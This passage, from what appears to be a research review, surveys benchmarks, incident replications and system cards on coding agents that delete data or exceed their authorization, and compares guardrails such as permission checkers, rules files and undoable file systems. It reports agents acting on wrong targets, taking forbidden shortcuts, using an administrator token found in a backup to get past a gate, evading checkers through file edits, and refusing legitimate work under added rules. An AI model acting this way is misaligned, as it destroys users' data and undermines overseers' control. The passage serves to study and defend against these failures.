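Fixed rules determine whether a run counts as overeager. Two reviewers checked a sample of 50 runs, 25 of which the rules had flagged. Qu and colleagues count 19 of those flags as correct, a precision of 0.76. The stricter reviewer flagged only 15 runs, which would make the precision 0.60. The rules flagged every run that either reviewer did.

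All the false alarms came from scenarios in which a file changes between the agent's check and its action. A faulty rule flagged these runs whenever the final record of the files was empty. In the repeat, these scenarios made up about 18% of Claude Code's flagged runs and none of OpenHands's. The fault therefore exaggerates the gap between the two products, but its effect is too small to explain the whole gap.

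Qu and colleagues report that the study's highest rate, 27.7%, comes from 500 runs, but no whole number of runs out of 500 comes to 27.7%. Some runs are probably missing from that result.

### When the request does not name the target

A user who asks an agent to delete "the old one" may have a particular branch in mind that the agent cannot identify. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested how agents handle such requests. Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, which appeared in July, has 69 types of operations task, such as deleting a stale branch, restarting a service or clearing out stored files. They based each type on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behavior of a real tool, and wrote 32 versions of the request that differ in three respects:

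- Clarity of intent has four levels, from a full statement of the action to a vague hint.
- Certainty of target also has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase that fits several objects.
- Blast radius has two levels, a contained system and a shared or production one.

The system, the tools and the correct action stay the same across all 32 versions, so any difference in behavior should come from the wording. After each run, a program checks what changed. Deleting the wrong branch counts as a wrong target. Using a broader command than the task needs counts as exceeding the scope, even if the command reaches the right branch.

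Ji and colleagues report that agents crossed at least one of these boundaries in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Across all runs, the five combinations of agent and model overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3%. Codex, for example, did exactly what the user intended in 15.5% of all runs and overstepped in 32.6%, so it acted in 48.1% of runs and overstepped in 67.8% of those.

The choice of denominator can change which agent looks safest. With the model DeepSeek-v4, the open-source coding agent OpenCode had one of the lowest rates among runs in which it acted. But it had the highest rate across all runs, because it acted in 83% of them while the other agents often stopped.

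How the request described the target mattered most. When it gave the target's full name, agents that acted did only what the user intended in 67.9% of runs. With the vaguest descriptions, this fell to 8.6%, and agents acted on a wrong target in 75.1%. Some of this drop is built into the experiment, because an agent choosing among several matching branches will usually pick the wrong one. It is more telling that agents still acted in 36% to 81% of runs with the vaguest targets, depending on the combination, when they could have asked the user which target was meant.

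Vague intent did less harm than a vague target, because an agent that knows the exact target can often work out what to do with it. Correct actions still fell from 50.9% to 29.4% of the runs in which agents acted. Naming the exact branch, database or service is therefore a simple precaution, but even with a fully named target, agents exceeded the scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted.

Agents exceeded the scope most often on tasks that involve live systems. They did so in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring tasks and 59.8% on deployment and traffic tasks, compared with 14.4% on issue-tracking tasks. A change to traffic rules or data retention can affect every service that shares the setting, whereas an issue or a branch is a single object.

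### Why a larger blast radius barely restrained the agents

The agents in UnderspecBench were barely more cautious when the request described a shared or production system rather than a contained one. The share of runs in which they acted fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%, and refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%. Their actions were also no more accurate.

Ji and colleagues' explanation is that agents ask when a fact is obviously missing. An unclear target raises an obvious question, such as which of three branches the user means. The word "production" signals danger but doesn't point to a missing fact, so the agent goes ahead with the action it has already chosen. The data fit this explanation fairly well. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but in the example Ji and colleagues give, a larger blast radius raised the rate of questions only from 42.0% to 47.1%.

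The design may exaggerate the effect. The experiment used only two levels of blast radius and varied them only through the wording of the request, while the system the agent could inspect stayed the same. High stakes should matter most when the target is unclear, because asking takes a few seconds and a wrong guess could destroy a database. They are no reason to refuse a request that clearly names its target, since the user may want that change in production.

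UnderspecBench has other weaknesses. Two of its three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are small, and all agents ran without approval prompts. Ji and colleagues call their rates a lower bound, but this is hard to accept because approval prompts and more complete requests would both tend to reduce the rates. Their results table also contains an error. By their definitions, correct runs, oversteps and runs in which the agent did neither should add up to 100%, but they add up to between 115% and 121%. The first two figures match the separately reported rates of action, so the mistake is probably in the third.

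### Acting beyond the user's authorization

Newer models also overstep. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of 286 tasks in ten fields, including 32 in software development, expanded from 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Each task lists in advance which actions are unauthorized and puts some pressure on the agent to take one. For example, the permitted route may need more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or an urgent item may sit next to the one the agent should work on.

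Four models attempted every task in three harnesses and at two levels of reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs in total. They took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. The overall rate barely changed with reasoning effort, at 19.3% for the lower level and 19.1% for the higher. Agents completed 92.2% of the tasks, and configurations that completed more tasks were no more or less likely to take unauthorized actions.

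Zhang and colleagues count data loss as one of ten kinds of direct harm, along with privacy breaches and financial loss, but give no separate rate for it, so the results do not show how often agents destroyed data. The closest evidence comes from 91 pairs of tasks that differ in whether the unauthorized action would cause direct harm of any kind. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it was harmful and in 20.8% when it was not, a difference that chance could explain. As in UnderspecBench, the prospect of serious harm did little to restrain the agents.

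The overall rate also combines accidents with attacks, because 118 of the 286 tasks contain material planted by an attacker. Including the attacks probably doesn't inflate the rate, since in 87 matched pairs, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and in 17.6% when a malicious instruction was present.

Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Agents may ask more on tasks where they would have behaved well anyway, so this difference doesn't prove that asking prevents oversteps. In 214 of the 313 runs that contained both a question and an unauthorized action, the agent asked only after its first unauthorized action. Another model played the user and answered whenever an agent contacted it, which real users may not do.

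Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of an overstep, the chance of at least one in three runs would be:

`1 − (1 − 0.192)^3 ≈ 0.47`

Only 24.3% of the combinations of agent and task had an overstep. This suggests that the same agent tends to overstep repeatedly on certain tasks and rarely on others. A developer who watches an agent handle one cleanup correctly may therefore learn little about how it will handle the next one.

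### Rebuilding real accidents

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 reported incidents, using the method they had applied to the Replit deletion. Forty-eight of the replications involve no attacker and so test ordinary accidents. In these, each of five models caused the reported harm in 20% to 31% of its sessions. In the controls, which lack the suspected hazard, harm occurred in at most 1% of sessions.

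In 64 of 164 harmful sessions with two of the models, the agent had already read output that revealed the hazard, such as a list of zero-byte files. In all 164, the agent acted without first mentioning the danger. A warning sign in the data may therefore have as little effect as the word "production" in a request, unless something connects it to the next command.

The researchers also tested ten of the destructive accident scenarios in real products, with approval prompts off. Codex CLI with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 each caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, all in the same scenario. It involved files that existed on the computer only as placeholders for copies in Apple's iCloud storage. The agents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals.

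Neither product repeated the Replit deletion or the Terraform deletion at DataTalks.Club. In the Replit case, both models asked for permission because of the code freeze. But each product ran each scenario only three times, and an agent that makes the mistake in a third of its runs would still have about a 30% chance of avoiding it in all three.

Twelve of the 108 replications, including versions of the Kiro and Terraform deletions, still produced no harm after repeated fixes and tests on older models. Wang and colleagues point out that reports of such accidents usually describe the harmful command but little of the conversation before it. A failed replication could therefore be missing part of the original situation, so it does not show that current agents would avoid the same accident.

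### What developers test before release

AI companies run their own tests and describe them in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in tests using realistic browsing and workplace environments, the model is "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. The finding combines data loss with unauthorized transactions, excessive access and attempts to get around controls, so the improvement for data loss alone could be larger or smaller.

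OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results from a narrower test, which checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI built the test after a July 2026 incident in which agents in its security evaluations broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. This is an improvement on a known failure, but it is weaker evidence about deletion, because an agent can stay on the authorized database and still delete the wrong table.

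Developers had already complained about GPT-5.6. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) summarizes reports that the model deleted files and entire databases without authorization, after OpenAI had warned of potential risks. The entry is AI-generated, like the one that wrongly described Replit's data loss as permanent, so its details need checking. If the entry has the order of events right, OpenAI knew of the danger, but its warning did not prevent the deletions.

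Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview lists tests under the heading "destructive or reckless actions in pursuit of user-assigned goals". One is a dedicated test on a synthetic backend, an imitation of the systems behind an application. Another uses resampling, in which a model generates a response again from an existing starting point.

In its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. It rates the model's overall behavior as about the same as Opus 4.8's and slightly worse than that of the earlier Mythos Preview.

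Anthropic also studied Mythos 5's internal activity and concluded that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive while it takes them. If so, they differ from the accident at Wisp, where the agent apparently misjudged what its command would do. Explaining the command might have helped that agent, but it would do less for a model that already recognizes the violation.

These documents do not support a ranking of current models by how often they delete data. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong post reviewing OpenAI's system card, judges that GPT-5.6 Sol was "a lot worse at this than Opus and Fable". It also objects to drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from tests on mundane tasks. Zhang and colleagues did not test Opus or Fable, but in their experiment GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 15.4% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 17.9%.

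There is some independent evidence of progress. On 63 of the replications, including attacks, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models in their main experiment. The comparison excludes another 30 replications where Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies, which might have changed the result. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since publishing the cards discussed here.

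### Why the rates differ so much

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in several of these tests, and its failure rate ranged from 10% to 48%:

| Test | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's difficult or impossible tasks | Going beyond the authorized target | 48% |
| Wang and colleagues' replications without an attacker | Causing the harm in the report | 24% |
| Zhang and colleagues' 286 tasks | Taking a listed unauthorized action | 10.5% to 19.9% |
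| Wang and colleagues' ten destructive accidents, in Codex CLI | Causing the harm in the report | 10% |

Differences between the tasks explain much of this spread. When a task is impossible within its limits, an agent has to break them to finish, but every task in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has a permitted solution. Across all of Wang and colleagues' replications, including attacks, differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explained only 2%.

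The results also depend on how each experiment defines failure. Qu and colleagues count an agent that merely reads a password file without authorization, and Ji and colleagues count a command that is broader than necessary. In a replication of a deletion, the agent fails only if it deletes files or records. An agent could do badly on the first two measures without destroying anything.

Results also vary with the harness, as they did for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and OpenHands. A rate measured in one product therefore may not apply to another that uses the same model.

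### From test rates to everyday use

All these rates describe what happens once an agent is in a risky situation. The chance of an accident on an ordinary task also depends on how often such situations arise:

`accidents per task = share of tasks with a trap × failure rate in a trap`

If an agent fails in 20% of traps and 1 task in 500 contains a trap, it will have an accident in about 1 task in 2,500. If 1 task in 20 contains a trap, it will have one in about 1 task in 100. These trap frequencies are hypothetical, and none of the experiments measured the real one. A benchmark failure rate of 20% therefore does not mean that one in five of a developer's requests will go wrong, and it is compatible with the low rate of serious damage in session logs.

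Comparisons within an experiment carry over to everyday use better than the error rates do. If naming the target greatly reduces mistakes when everything else stays the same, it will probably help in real projects too, though perhaps by a different amount.

Everyday use could be riskier than the tests because real sessions are longer. Zhang and colleagues limited each run to five minutes and 35 steps, and the median session in Wang and colleagues' experiment lasted between 3 and 12 steps, depending on the model. Real coding sessions average more than 100 tool calls. In such short tests, there is little chance that the harness will condense the conversation and drop the user's instruction.

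## Tests of approval checks, stated limits and undo

Most of these experiments switched off approval prompts, so they show what agents attempt but not whether a guardrail would have stopped them. To find that out, researchers have mostly tested permission checkers, especially the one in Claude Code, which Anthropic calls auto mode.

Anthropic built auto mode after several incidents among its own staff. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted migrations against a production database. Approval prompts offered limited protection, because users approved 93% of them (97% in the company's later count). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature as a preview on March 24. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode unless someone has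 chosen another mode, so its errors also affect people who never thought about permissions.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts tool calls into three groups. Calls that only read or search files run at once. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, on the reasoning that the user can review and reverse them with Git. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the permission checker.

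The checker first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the calls it has flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent could not use them to persuade the checker to approve a call, and removed the output mainly because it might contain an attacker's instructions.

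A checker can make two kinds of error:

`miss rate = out-of-scope actions approved ÷ all out-of-scope actions`

`false-block rate = authorized actions blocked ÷ all authorized actions`

Neither the miss rate nor the share of authorized actions blocked means much alone. A checker that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero. One that blocked 30% of actions at random would miss 70% of the out-of-scope actions and block 30% of the authorized ones. The two rates add up to 100% for any random checker, so a useful checker needs a total well below that.

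Anthropic's figures easily meet this test. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real out-of-scope actions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, both taken from employees' sessions. The quick first stage alone missed 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, so adding the second stage blocks fewer ordinary calls but misses more out-of-scope actions.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. All 52 came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample excludes damage that nobody noticed.

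False blocks cause the user little trouble, because the checker returns the reason for the block to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent caused production-level harm that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But some users may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, so the checker may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

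Codex relies more on its sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that most commands run inside the sandbox without approval, and a second agent reviews only those that need to cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual prompts, and that the second agent approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. Like the users' 97%, the 99% figure doesn't show how many dangerous actions got through.

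### A stress test with vague requests

The first independent test of auto mode found far higher error rates. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for four kinds of operations work: deleting old Git branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The requests vary in how clear the action is, how many objects fit the description and whether the target system is low-impact or high-impact. An answer key lists the objects the agent may change.

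In April 2026, they ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on these requests and judged each of the 253 changes it attempted:

| Actions | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that reached the checker | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

For the actions that reached the checker, its two error rates add up to 102%, so it did no better on them than random blocking.

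The test environment partly explains the edits that skipped the checker. Ji and colleagues simulated the cluster and the file storage with lists kept in the project folder. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the list, and auto mode allowed this as a routine project edit. Editing a list wouldn't delete files from real cloud storage, so 70.3% is a fairer measure than 81.0%. But some projects do contain files that control live systems, such as the Terraform state file at DataTalks.Club.

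Auto mode also approved 17 of 22 out-of-scope deletions in tasks that asked for old branches to be cleaned up. Anthropic itself uses this kind of request as an example of one that doesn't authorize a batch deletion. Ji and colleagues suspect that the checker reacts to the size of a command, since it rarely flagged commands deleting a single branch that belonged to someone else. They acknowledge that the mix of tasks explains part of this pattern.

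The checker was stricter with high-impact targets but not much more accurate. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while its false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks.

These results don't refute Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic sampled mistakes from everyday work, while Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side and described them vaguely. Ji and colleagues also tested one model, ran each request once, and had another model judge the actions. A person who checked 50 of those judgments agreed with 44.

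### Rules that nobody had stated

A checker can approve the wrong action because it judges badly or because it lacks the information it needs. To distinguish these causes, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. They recorded every action the agents submitted to their checkers, then resubmitted the same actions without executing them, changing one condition at a time.

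In the original runs, the checkers approved 54% to 93% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 10% to 37% of the authorized ones. For each product, the two rates add up to between 91% and 111%.

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one request, for example, the user asked the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of ticket numbers but didn't say whose files. The agent proposed deleting another user's files, and the checker approved. Under the answer key, only the user's own files were in scope. A careful person who saw only the request could have made the same mistake.

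Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating its limits. For a cleanup task like this one, the sentence permits the agent to delete only files that are in `dev`, owned by `alex` and part of `auth`. Each condition excludes files that the original wording allowed. A colleague's file now fails the ownership condition even if its ticket number is in the range. The limits also exclude a file like `obj-dev-billing-4812`, which appears in Ji and colleagues' answer key, because it belongs to billing, not `auth`. With the ownership rule in the request, the checker blocked the deletion it had approved earlier.

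The effect was large for all three products:

| Product | Miss rate in the original run | Miss rate on replay | With limits stated | False-block rate on replay | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, which making a checker stricter cannot do. The stated rule specified which deletions the checker should allow as well as which it should block.

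The first two columns also show that the decisions were unstable. In three rounds with the same 24 out-of-scope actions and nothing added to the request, Claude Code's checker approved 13, 10 and 16. A single test on so few actions is therefore a poor basis for ranking the products. The rates also leave out any file edits that bypass a checker, because Yang and colleagues counted only actions that reached one.

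Stated limits helped even more at the earlier stage, when the agents chose which actions to propose. When the agents did all 128 tasks again with the limits in the request, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Originally, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that ended exactly as the answer key required also rose, from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often wasted effort on writing to memory files it wasn't allowed to change.

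Finding no cases in 384 runs doesn't prove that the risk is zero. If agents overstepped in 0.8% of such tasks, 384 independent runs would still show none about one time in twenty.

### Why a stronger checker did not help

Yang and colleagues also replayed the original requests after replacing the checker with a more capable model from the same company. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. The more capable model did no better because the answer depended on a rule it had no way to deduce.

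In an apparent exception, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

In a further comparison, nine models all judged the actions using the same procedure. Even the setting that best separated the two kinds of action missed 29% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 30% of the authorized ones.

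More information about the target did little by itself to lower the miss rate. The pooled rate was 58% with the standard input, 62% when the models could also read the output of earlier commands, and 59% when they also got each object's owner and status. A colleague's ownership of a file is no reason to block its deletion unless something limits the user to their own files.

Command output and object details became useful once the request stated the limits. The pooled miss rate fell to 9% with the standard input, 2% with command output and 1% with the details of each object. For example, a command that cancels a job by its number doesn't show whose job it is, so a checker told "only Alex's jobs" must still find out who owns it. In these cases, the miss rate was 60% without the command output and 4% with it.

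Anthropic hides command output from its checker. It found that including the output together with the agent's messages made the checker worse at catching overeager actions, and hiding it also protects against attacks. But without the output, a checker cannot reliably enforce a limit that depends on ownership. Anthropic has since made at least one exception, by giving the checker the repository's status before a Git command that could discard uncommitted work.

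### Unauthorized but "low risk"

The checker approved some out-of-scope actions even when it had the rule and applied it correctly. Codex's checker rates each action on how well the request authorizes it and how much harm it could do. In one replay with stated limits, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium risk. In 15 of those 16 approvals, its written reason mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

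The checker in effect weighed permission against harm, and it allowed some actions with low authorization ratings because it rated their harm as small. If a low authorization rating had always led to a block, Codex would have missed 6 of the 84 actions (7%) instead of 22 (26%). The stricter rule might also block authorized work that the checker mistakenly gives a low authorization rating.

Letting minor oversteps through is defensible if the checker estimates the harm correctly. But whether a deletion can be undone depends on which copies exist, and the command often doesn't show that. Grigorev also expected to find the previous night's snapshot.

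### Who supplies the limits?

Yang and colleagues took their limits from the benchmark's answer key, so the eight statements that covered all 128 tasks were complete and correct. They did not test partial or mistaken limits. A real user has to work out in advance which distinctions will matter, and may not know that the storage also holds a colleague's files. In another experiment that Yang and colleagues point to, agents received only an explanation of the terms for the environment and still acted on wrong targets in 40% to 49% of the runs that changed something.

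Yang and colleagues' result agrees with the pilot by Qu and colleagues, in which a passage on consent sharply reduced overeager actions. It is more encouraging than the results from UnderspecBench, where agents often exceeded the scope even when the target was fully named. The tasks differ, though, and unlike Lee and colleagues, Yang and colleagues put no obstacle in the agent's way that would tempt it to break a stated limit.

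Several accidents in the case reports happened despite a stated limit. Lemkin had declared a freeze. Grigorev had asked for only the duplicates to be deleted, but then accepted a command that affected more than he realized. At PocketOS, an instruction to "stay in staging" would probably have changed nothing, since the agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Stated limits work best at preventing an agent from choosing the wrong scope, and are weaker when the agent is wrong about what it is connected to.

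An agent could instead ask about the missing limit. Yang and colleagues recommend this, but did not measure how many questions it would take.

### Rules learned from past failures

Another way to get limits without an answer key is to derive general rules from earlier mistakes. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2027) condensed 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 rules. Each rule specifies when it applies, what to avoid, which exceptions are allowed and what to do instead. Under the rule on changing files, for instance, the agent must first list the exact targets and stop if the effect looks unexpectedly broad. The agent loads only the rules that fit its current instruction.

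The rules were tested on 100 tasks that had not been used to write them. Claude Code, running the small model Haiku 4.5, did each task three times with the rules and three times without. With the rules, the share of runs with abnormal behavior fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share that fully succeeded rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. But the agent also needlessly refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of the runs with the rules, and in none of the runs without them.

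The 69% figure is high because every task contains one planted problem, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. "Abnormal" also covers much more than destructive actions, including invented results. The held-out tasks come from the same collection as the failures the rules were based on, so new kinds of mistakes may be harder to prevent. The three reviewers could see which runs had used the rules.

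AgentGuard's rules remain text in the prompt, and nothing stops the agent from breaking them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares a rules file with a gate, a program that rejects destructive requests whatever the agent has read. With a neutral file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. When the gate was in place, it denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one step, an agent tried seven times to purge a calendar, using every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate refused each time. The experiment's preset analysis was inconclusive for every comparison, so the counts are only suggestive. The calendar case closely resembles what happened at PocketOS, where there was no gate to block the agent.

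### Holding changes until someone has seen them

All these checks happen before anyone knows an action's effects. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of file damage and concluded that a command's text doesn't reliably show what the command does. They built YoloFS, a file system that lets the agent work first and makes its changes provisional.

YoloFS shows the agent a normal disk but puts its changes in a separate holding area. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to any earlier snapshot. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real disk or discards them. The agent cannot commit them itself. YoloFS works in the operating system, so the agent can't get around it by using a Python script instead of `rm`. Undo can't make a leaked password secret again,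 so YoloFS can also prompt the user before a program opens a sensitive file.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command does hidden damage, such as a code checker that also deletes source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11. With it, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 and accepted the changes as part of the job in the other 3. In one of those 3, a deployment script deleted the source folder, and the agent mentioned the deletion but considered it normal. The original files were still safe, but only until the user committed the changes.

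On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code completed 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it, and needed the user's permission 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. The permission count excludes the final review, which is the user's most important decision with YoloFS. Users may take that review more seriously than repeated permission prompts, as they do with Claude Code's plans. But someone who cannot program may not recognize which missing file matters.

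A larger test by another team was less favorable. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid damaging behavior in the tools used for 102 tasks and paired each task with a harmless version that had the same request and command. They compared auto mode and YoloFS with their own system, Caper. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, shows the observed effects to a separate model, and keeps the result only if that model approves.

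| Guardrail | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 35.3% | 22.5% | Never blocks |
| Caper | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode helped little because the dangerous command and its twin look identical. With YoloFS, the agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 runs. Of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. These figures appear to describe what the agent left behind before a user's final review, so they show how reliably the agent cleans up, not how much damage would reach the real disk. Wu and colleagues conclude that someone other than the agent should judge the effects, and their results support this, though they were testing their own design.

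In one test task, the user asked the agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`, a command that also drops three tables. Auto mode approved the command. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the checker blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

The same model did better when it saw a command's effects than when it had to predict them from the files the command used. When predicting, it prevented slightly more harm but blocked 61.8% of the harmless counterparts.

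Both systems protect local files, and in that migration the database was a local file. A production database usually runs on another company's servers, where neither system can undo a change. Caper cuts off network access for this reason. That would have stopped the commands at Wisp and PocketOS, but it would also have stopped any legitimate work on their systems. The nearest equivalent for a hosted database is a disposable branch, like the one Netlify gives each agent run.

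### Which guardrail stops which failure

The table below compares the guardrails with the failure patterns found in the incident collections. Several of the most dependable guardrails have never had a controlled test. The case for a limited token, for example, rests on how permissions work rather than on test results. None of the guardrails prevents the AI from giving a false report, but the user can check its report against a list of changes from the file system.

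| Guardrail | Prevents | Only makes recoverable | Cost in interruptions | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits stated in the request | Most actions with the wrong scope, if the limits are right | Nothing | None during the task, but someone has to write them | Moderate: 384 clean reruns, with limits from an answer key |
| General written rules | Some repeated mistakes | Nothing | Needless refusals, in 19.3% of Dai and Wang's runs | Moderate that they help, strong that agents still break them |
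| Approval prompts | Actions that the user recognizes as wrong | Nothing | High | Strong that people miss most dangerous commands |
| Permission checkers | Plainly dangerous commands, and wrong scope once limits are stated | Nothing | Low | Moderate: three products missed 54–93% of out-of-scope actions on vague requests and 8–26% with limits stated |
| Checking effects first (Caper) | Hidden damage to local files | Nothing | Low, with about three seconds per check | Limited: one test, by its designers |
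| Holding file changes (YoloFS) | Unapproved access to protected files | Changed or deleted local files, until the user commits | 0.4 per routine task, plus a final review | Moderate: two tests with different results |
| Sandboxes | Damage outside the permitted folders and networks | Nothing | A request whenever work crosses the boundary | Clear mechanism; Vyskočil and colleagues propose a design without testing it |
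| Limited tokens and read-only database users | Misuse of borrowed credentials, and writes to the wrong environment | Nothing | None until a task needs more access | Clear mechanism and case reports, no controlled test |
| Separate environments | Tests and experiments on live data | Nothing | A separate step to publish | Moderate: no wipes in 15 sessions of the rebuilt Replit case |
| Safer tools, such as Prisma 8 | Misread commands that the tool no longer offers | Nothing | Confirmation of destructive changes | Clear mechanism, no test |
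| Soft delete, as at Railway | Nothing | Deletions it covers, within the waiting period | None | Clear mechanism and case reports |
| Separate, tested backups | Nothing | Everything up to the last copy | None | Strong case reports, no controlled test |
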